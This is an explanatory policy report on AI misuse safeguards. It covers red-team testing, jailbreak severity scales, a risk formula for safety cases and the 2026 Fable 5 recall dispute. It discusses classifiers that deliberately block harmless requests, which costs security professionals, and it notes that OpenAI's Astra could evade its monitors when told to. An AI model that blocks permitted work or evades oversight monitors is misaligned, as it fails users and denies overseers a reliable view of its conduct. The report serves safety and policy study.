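A test can also overstate the risk from amateurs, because professional testers are usually much better at getting past safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make a test more informative. Experts first choose requests that represent what an attacker would need. The developer then hires skilled testers, pays them well for successes, and gives them at least the resources and information that a real attacker would have. Testers shouldn't own shares in the company. The developer also shouldn't train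 the safeguards on the testers' prompts, beyond the routine fixes it would make for a public product, because the safeguards could then become good at stopping only those testers.

Some outside organisations now measure how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests.

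Sol achieved this result even though it had refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI had strengthened Sol's classifiers, which may have stopped much of what the model itself didn't refuse. The two tests may also have used quite different attacks. Either way, the refusal rate alone would have been a poor guide to how well the product was protected.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. For chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, ten of them would raise those figures to about 13% and 44%. A buyer might assume the two products were equally safe and not expect such large differences.

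Nor is getting past safeguards only a laboratory exercise: US government auditors at the GAO did it with four common chatbots in spring 2026.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Fable 5's cyber classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws. Anthropic deliberately has them block some probably harmless requests too. It calls this last group the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

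Because of the margin, someone can use a jailbreak to get an answer that Anthropic would have blocked out of caution, but still be unable to get help with an attack. As of June 30, Anthropic thought that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was of this minor kind, and nobody had found a universal one. An assessor who only counted reported jailbreaks would therefore have overestimated the residual risk.

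The cost falls on legitimate users. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 950 | 100,000 (1%) |
| Wide margin | 990 | 300,000 (3%) |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 200,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. These figures are also invented, but the trade-off is hard to avoid when nearly all users are honest. It could be well worth making if one of those 40 requests would have led to an attack on a power grid, but not if all 40 came from people who could have got the same answer from a weaker model.

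Security professionals probably lose the most, since their work looks most like an attacker's. Anthropic considers debugging, patching, responding to incidents and security training harmless, but SecurityBrief UK says Fable 5 may still block such a request if its classifiers can't clearly tell it is safe. The classifier that Anthropic added after a dispute over one bypass in June increased the number of harmless requests flagged in routine coding and debugging.

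Fable 5 makes blocking less disruptive by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of none. Programmes that give vetted defenders a less restricted version also help, because the developer can then set a wider safety margin for everybody else. The developer has to estimate the residual risk of the less restricted version separately.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

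When someone finds a jailbreak after release, the developer has to decide whether it changes the residual risk enough to justify new safeguards or even withdrawing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic said the industry had no agreed way to make that decision. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it proposed four measures:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak could greatly speed up even an expert |
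| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, and the other two measures how quickly the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

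Anthropic later published an early draft of the full framework and a list of what Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't meant to stop. The draft's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November in the style of CVSS, the scale that security teams use for software flaws.

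A shared scale should make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious jailbreak, or for a government to overreact to a trivial one. But scores on some of the four measures go out of date faster than others. A jailbreak's breadth may stay the same for months, while its discoverability can go from lowest to highest as soon as somebody posts the jailbreak online. A developer would be wise to treat any broad and powerful jailbreak as if it were already public.

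Capability gain has the same weakness as marginal risk. As other models improve, the same jailbreak scores lower even though attackers can do just as much damage with it.

Scoring each jailbreak separately can also miss combinations. Three narrow jailbreaks might each score low on breadth but together cover every step of an attack.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banking systems. The harm has begun by then, so the scores are most useful if they also trigger action on a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet.

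### A safety case for safeguards

To estimate residual risk, a developer has to consider test results, classifiers and response plans together. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could do this in a safety case. Their example is an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

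The developer wants to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, keeps the expected harm below a set limit. It has to defend three main claims:

- The assistant can't push the risk over the limit in any way except by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

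Most of the work goes into the second claim. Testers try to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. If the real product would have banned a tester's account, the developer lets the tester continue but adds the time needed to get a new account. The resulting curve shows how much time an attacker must spend to get a given amount of help.

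The next step is to ask whether that delay would stop anyone. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is just the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards lower it by using up some of the attackers' time:

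p_safeguarded(t + E) = p_unmitigated(t)

An attacker who needs time *t* with the model without safeguards needs *t* + *E* with the safeguarded one, where *E* is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model, subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist, and treats the difference as the added risk.

Suppose ten people a year each spend six months on an attack:

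| Situation | Chance of success per person | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.8% | 0.08 | None |
| Unmitigated assistant | 10% | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In the last row, each person spends four of the six months getting past the safeguards, which leaves two months for the attack. The safeguards remove about 98% of the added risk without making any request impossible. But a universal jailbreak that cut those four months to a few days would restore nearly all of that risk.

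The developer keeps testing after release, and promises to fix any serious weakness within a month or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With their example numbers, the risk took about three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to make use of the jailbreak, so a one-month response was fast enough.

Responding after a jailbreak is reported would be far too slow for many cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to complete the Zero Energy range, so an attacker with a working jailbreak might finish before the developer had confirmed the report. Clymer and colleagues treat threats that develop this quickly as an open question, and say the argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced round-the-clock response teams, which should help,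 but safeguards against cyberattacks have to depend more on preventing the first success than on reacting to it.

The third claim is easy to overlook. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company then raised its rating of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Testing a classifier thoroughly before release does little good if nobody checks that it is still on where it should be.

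Theft defeats the third claim entirely. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by assuming that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That may be fair for novices, but not for a state that could steal the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't make the claim at all, and can't restrict access later if the risk rises. It would need a different argument, for example that the model helps society defend itself more than it helps attackers. In the formula, better defences would lower the damage *D* or the chance of success *p(t)*, but wouldn't make the model harder to misuse.

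The formula also has many uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack next year or how long they will persist, and Clymer and colleagues call their version a "toy model". The formula is probably most useful for showing which assumptions matter. If the result changes completely when the delay falls from four months to one, the developer knows to test the length of the delay next.

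### Low risk because the model is limited

Developers also have to consider *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. This could make an unmitigated model dangerous even if nobody tried to misuse it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophe. It bases this on claims about what the models can do in secret, how likely they are to be severely misaligned, and whether Anthropic's protections would prevent the harm.

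Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

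The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

This finding matters because the argument that a model is too limited to pose a threat gets weaker with each more capable model. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". A developer that relies on this argument needs working protections before those limits disappear, and needs to know how soon that might happen.

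The same model can also need mitigations for one danger but not for another. Mythos 5 was capable enough to be dangerous in the hands of a skilled hacker, so the low risk of such misuse depended on safeguards and restricted access. Its risk from misalignment could still be low because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe on its own.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how hard it will be to rely on protections instead. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but its written reasoning is also harder to monitor, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Fewer flags are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than they would have been for the older model. OpenAI says it needs ways to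 check its models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

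## How the US government decides, and the Fable 5 case

The US government may disagree with a developer's judgment that safeguards make a dangerous model safe to sell. It did so in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after release. Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had ordered a review procedure for such models, but it wasn't ready, so officials used export controls instead.

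### Executive Order 14409

Under the White House's June 2 order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The decision is based on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which the responsible departments had 60 days to develop.

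Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition of a covered model. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners' access comes after the government's.

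An earlier draft of the order set the window at 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. One concern was that voluntary review could become a licensing system. The final order has a shorter window and states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

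The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps in the voluntary design. Major developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The benchmark also measures only cyber capability, so a model could cross a company's threshold for biological weapons without becoming a covered frontier model.

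### Does the government count the safeguards?

The public text of the order doesn't settle whether officials should judge a model with or without its safeguards. The benchmark must assess "advanced cyber capabilities", which most naturally means what the model can do without its safeguards. But President Biden's 2023 order covered dangerous models even if developers supplied them with safeguards, and the new order has no similar clause. A developer could argue that the benchmark should apply to the product it plans to sell, with its safeguards.

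The framework that officials showed companies in August apparently leaves the question open too. The White House hasn't published it, but sources told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. "Capabilities" suggests judging the model without safeguards, while an assessment of "risks" could take them into account.

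Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Testers would still need a helpful-only version to assess the model without safeguards.

The framework excludes open models, according to Axios. That is a strange gap in a national security review, because the government's only chance to stop a dangerous open model is to review it before release.

An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gave the clearest hint about the government's standard. The official said that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats, because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This sounds like a standard based on capability alone. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, Fable would meet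 it no matter how good its safeguards were.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times beforehand and that the government hadn't objected. The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, alongside the UK AI Security Institute and private testers.

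On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Commerce Department sent a directive at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

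The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the American organisations using Mythos 5 to defend critical software.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

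The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could access the dangerous abilities, since it had approved the organisations that got Mythos 5. The abilities hadn't changed, so a standard based on capability alone can't explain why either model returned.

### The government's case

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a social media post on June 13. New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026) quotes much of it. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". He said the government imposed the export control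 "reluctantly" and hoped to lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem.

He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He wrote that the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly call a jailbreak that made the weapon usable "not serious". This argument would be strong if the jailbreak had given users the abilities that make Mythos dangerous, but whether it did was the main point in dispute.

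Other accounts describe different motives for the government's decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

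These motives call for different remedies. A better classifier could fix a jailbreak, but it wouldn't patch the government's computers or remove an intruder who had access to Mythos. The government accepted a new classifier and partial access. That fits Sacks's account fairly well, but it also fits the official's remark, because by then the government had had two and a half weeks to strengthen its systems.

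Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military use of its models. Sacks denied that the export control was connected to earlier disputes. But Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company, which made Sacks's denial harder to believe.

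### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

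When the controls ended, Anthropic published the results of its comparison tests. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models.

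Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had received the kind of help that defenders need from AI. Her opinion adds some outside support, although Anthropic chose to show her the report.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government testers thought even the old safeguards were strong, so they probably didn't see the jailbreak as a general failure.

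The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Sacks complained that Anthropic wouldn't fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic thought the finding didn't justify a withdrawal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the takedown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic eventually built a fix, but the public record doesn't show whether it could have built one in the hours before the directive.

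The company also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** designated government testers will get models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will help them.
- **Information sharing:** Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test new safeguards.
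- **Joint research:** it will provide dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power.
- **A common standard:** it will work with the government and other companies on voluntary standards for security and testing.

The early-access commitment could prevent a similar dispute, because officials who test both the model and its safeguards can assess the inherent and residual risk before release. But much of this cooperation already existed and didn't prevent the dispute over Fable.

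### Does one bypass make a model unmitigated?

Both sides accepted that Amazon had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about how much this proved, and their arguments suggest two possible standards:

- **Any bypass:** once someone gets past the safeguards, the government judges the model as if it had none.
- **Dangerous capability:** the safeguards still count unless the bypass unlocks the abilities that make the unmitigated model dangerous.

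Sacks's argument is close to the any-bypass standard, and Anthropic's is close to the dangerous-capability standard, though neither side used these terms. The two standards lead to the same judgment about a universal jailbreak, but to different judgments about a narrow one that yields nothing a weaker model couldn't provide.

#### Testing the any-bypass standard

The any-bypass standard is easy to apply in a hurry. Officials who hear about a jailbreak on Thursday night can't know by Friday how far it reaches, and a weakness in one place makes others more likely. Suppose they first thought there was a 5% chance that Fable had a serious undiscovered jailbreak. If testers are three times as likely to find a minor one when a serious one also exists, the report should change the odds from 1:19 to 3:19:

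3 / (3 + 19) ≈ 14%

A rise from 5% to 14% could justify urgent tests, and perhaps a short pause. But applying the any-bypass standard means treating the probability as 100%, and a minor jailbreak is far too little evidence for that.

Determined testers will also find some way past almost any safeguard. If 500 people each have a 1% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. If a single jailbreak could take a model off the market, nearly every model would eventually be at risk, however good its safeguards. Developers would then have less reason to improve those safeguards or to invite outsiders to test them.

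The government could reply that it would apply the standard only to models as capable as Mythos. Fable's safeguards blocked access to the abilities of Mythos 5, whereas jailbreaking GPT-5.5 unlocks only the abilities of a weaker model. This is the most coherent version of the government's position, and it explains why officials left GPT-5.5 alone even though it could find the same flaws. But the standard would keep every model at Mythos's level from the public, probably including Astra, since jailbreaks sometimes get past Astra's refusals too.

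#### Testing the dangerous-capability standard

The dangerous-capability standard avoids that problem, and on the published evidence Amazon's jailbreak didn't meet it. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same exploit demonstration, officials can learn almost nothing from the demonstration about whether the public can access the abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy. However, it does not show that the technique would fail on harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published detailed results only for the flaws Amazon reported.

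A better test would apply the technique to work that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic's Firefox exploit test would be suitable, since Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Testers could measure the share of the gap that a jailbreak opens up:

share unlocked = (Fable's score with the jailbreak − 8.8%) / (88.4% − 8.8%)

If Fable scored 20% with the jailbreak, the share would be about 14%. If it scored 80%, the share would be about 89%, and an assessor should treat the model almost as if it had no safeguards for that kind of task. These scores for Fable are invented. Officials would also need to repeat the test on several kinds of task, because a jailbreak might work on one kind but not the others.

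The dangerous-capability standard also takes longer to apply, and the developer may be the only one with the models and staff to run the tests quickly. Anthropic had a strong interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor. The government could address both problems by allowing a short pause based on a credible report and extending it only if its own testers show that the technique unlocks dangerous abilities. CAISI would be an obvious choice to run these tests because it had already tested Fable's safeguards.

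The government may have had evidence it didn't publish. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts. But on the public evidence, the jailbreak was a good reason to investigate, not to keep the model from everyone for 19 days.

### Was there a legal basis?

The Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations, which control the export of sensitive goods and technology. Under these regulations, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that new rules normally need. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Fable directive as the first use of export controls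 to restrict access to an AI model.

Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule could clearly cover an engineer who handles Fable's weights, but it is much less clear that it covers a customer who types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control, and each has its own problems.

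| What the government controls | Whom it would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who ask for such help | The directive named the models, not particular outputs |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Export rules haven't traditionally covered remote use of software |

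Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions that Commerce cited. One provision covers military-intelligence uses by people and organisations from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But Commerce applied the directive to foreign nationals of every country, and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

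Even if Fable is a controlled technology, Commerce has to show that giving someone access amounts to releasing it. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable's customers see its answers but not its weights or source code.

Commerce's best response is probably that access lets a rival copy much of the technology through distillation. The comparison with ordinary software counts against this argument, because the deemed export rule excludes finished programs even though people can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from them.

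A House vote also suggests that the law didn't clearly cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House thought the bill was necessary because the existing rules hadn't traditionally covered such use.

The legal argument was therefore plausible for Anthropic's foreign employees but weak for most of its customers. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

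Export law is also badly suited to the underlying safety question. Its restrictions depend on who receives a technology and where they come from, while the danger from a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks. An American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate to justify a ban on all foreign access. The dispute therefore still depends on the evidence about the jailbreak.

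### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

On June 26, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had asked for the limited preview, and it shared the partners' names with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

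OpenAI had not announced a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and the government made its request before the public could use the model. The limit therefore looks more like a precaution based on the model's capability than a response to failed safeguards. Officials did not legally compel OpenAI to comply, but OpenAI had seen two weeks earlier what could happen to a company that refused a request.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system, whatever the order says. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees, describing a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, thinks it now appears settled that the government, not companies, will determine when a model is too dangerous.

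"Licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the strongest closed models in June and July. The government removed one from the market and asked for limits on another, then decided when each could reach the public. The term is an exaggeration if it means a law that forbids release without a permit, because no such federal law exists. Companies with less advanced models also seem likely to fall outside the framework.

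Some critics of the process don't object to the government having the power to block a model. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have legitimately restricted Mythos. Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, as long as the law guarded against political favouritism. Transformer takes a similar view and mainly objects that officials acted after release, without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

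The order could remedy some of these problems if the government follows it consistently. It provides for testing before release, which would spare customers a sudden shutdown. But in October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covered.

### Proposals for a fairer decision

Export controls are a precedent for making part of a classified process predictable. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that brought products under control, but kept its assessment methods classified. The government could similarly publish the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review of an AI model. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need a review.

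De Mooy wants the review to have a time limit. Once it expires, the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Officials would choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. In the Fable case, such rules would have required Commerce to explain the threat and what Anthropic had to fix. They might also have made it clearer which standard officials were applying.

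A default in favour of release risks letting a dangerous model through if the agency is slow or understaffed. Thirty days should be enough to run a cyber range many times, but perhaps not to investigate a surprising result or test the safeguards thoroughly. The government could reduce this risk by starting its tests while the model is still in development, as the order allows.

#### Independent assessors

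The NSA currently helps set the classified benchmark, and its director decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper by Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. These are nonprofit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already do classified work for the government. AI developers don't fund them, so the centres would have no financial stake in whether a model passed.

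Under the proposal, the assessors would report one of three results for each standard: "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold". They could also test whether the safeguards withstand repeated jailbreak attempts. The NSA director would then make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a budget of roughly $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

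The "undetermined" result would be especially useful because it would let officials take precautions without overstating the evidence. OpenAI did this when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Separate results for capability and safeguards would also have helped with Fable 5, since assessors could have reported both that the unmitigated model was dangerous and that its safeguards were strong.

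The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They depend on government departments for funding, and the Pentagon would commission the tests. A developer worried about political retaliation might also object that the NSA director could overrule the assessors. Still, a written technical record would make an arbitrary decision harder to defend in court or before Congress.

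#### The bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would move much of the decision to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would assign the decision |
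|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | A regulator would evaluate models and could block dangerous ones |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | The same basic structure, with the least detailed requirements |

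The MONITOR Act would in effect give the current system a basis in law. It would also require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so a slow regulator would delay release. Under a law that only allowed the government to block models, a developer could go ahead unless officials intervened in time.

In September, a coalition of advocacy groups called for similar powers in a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. The White House has moved a little in that direction. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

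A new law would need to specify what the regulator should judge. If the regulator could block any model with dangerous capabilities, it could block Fable 5 however good the safeguards were. If it had to find an unacceptable risk to the public, it would have to consider the safeguards, and both sides would need evidence of how well they worked. A sensible law would have the regulator choose which models to review based on their capabilities, then decide whether the public may use them based on the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

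The European Union already has statutory powers of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission can therefore act against a dangerous model without having to argue that a customer's question is an export.

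## What to disclose, to whom and when

No matter who decides whether to release a dangerous model, four other groups have to act on that decision or check it, and each needs different information.

| What the developer knows | Government | Outside evaluators | People who must fix flaws | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion about the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reasoning behind it | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
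| The test conditions | Yes | Yes | For their own product | In outline |
| Results before and after mitigations | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes, at least as ranges |
| Dangerous details | Where officials need them | Where a test needs them | For their own product | No |

Government officials need the most information, and need it first, because they can compare a model's abilities with what they know about hostile groups and warn the operators of power grids or banks. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

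Evaluators need a version of the model that won't refuse, enough time to use it, and permission to publish what they find. Software makers need a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it as soon as possible, but they have little use for the model's test scores.

The public, including customers, journalists, legislators and judges, doesn't need a working exploit to assess whether a decision was sensible. When the UK AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results, it gave the number of successful runs and described the error in its setup, neither of which would help anyone attack a real network. Dangerous details are usually a small part of what a developer knows, so they are a poor reason to withhold the rest.

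### Results before and after mitigations

A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model is weak or that its safeguards worked. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should therefore report results both with and without mitigations. Tests without mitigations estimate the harm if the safeguards fail, while tests with them give a lower limit on the harm, because somebody may later find a better jailbreak.

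Each combination of results calls for a different decision:

| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to sell, or even to publish the weights | Probably safe for now, but a stronger model would need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe to sell with restrictions, if the developer protects the weights | Not ready for any kind of release |

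The researchers, who all worked at FAR.AI, tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then used a model to turn some of these into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each of the four models complied.

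| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who sees only the accuracy figures could conclude that o1 and GPT-4o are equally dangerous, although GPT-4o complied several times as often. The same reader, given only the compliance figures, could conclude that o1 is no more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro and miss that anyone who stole o1's weights would get a much more capable model.

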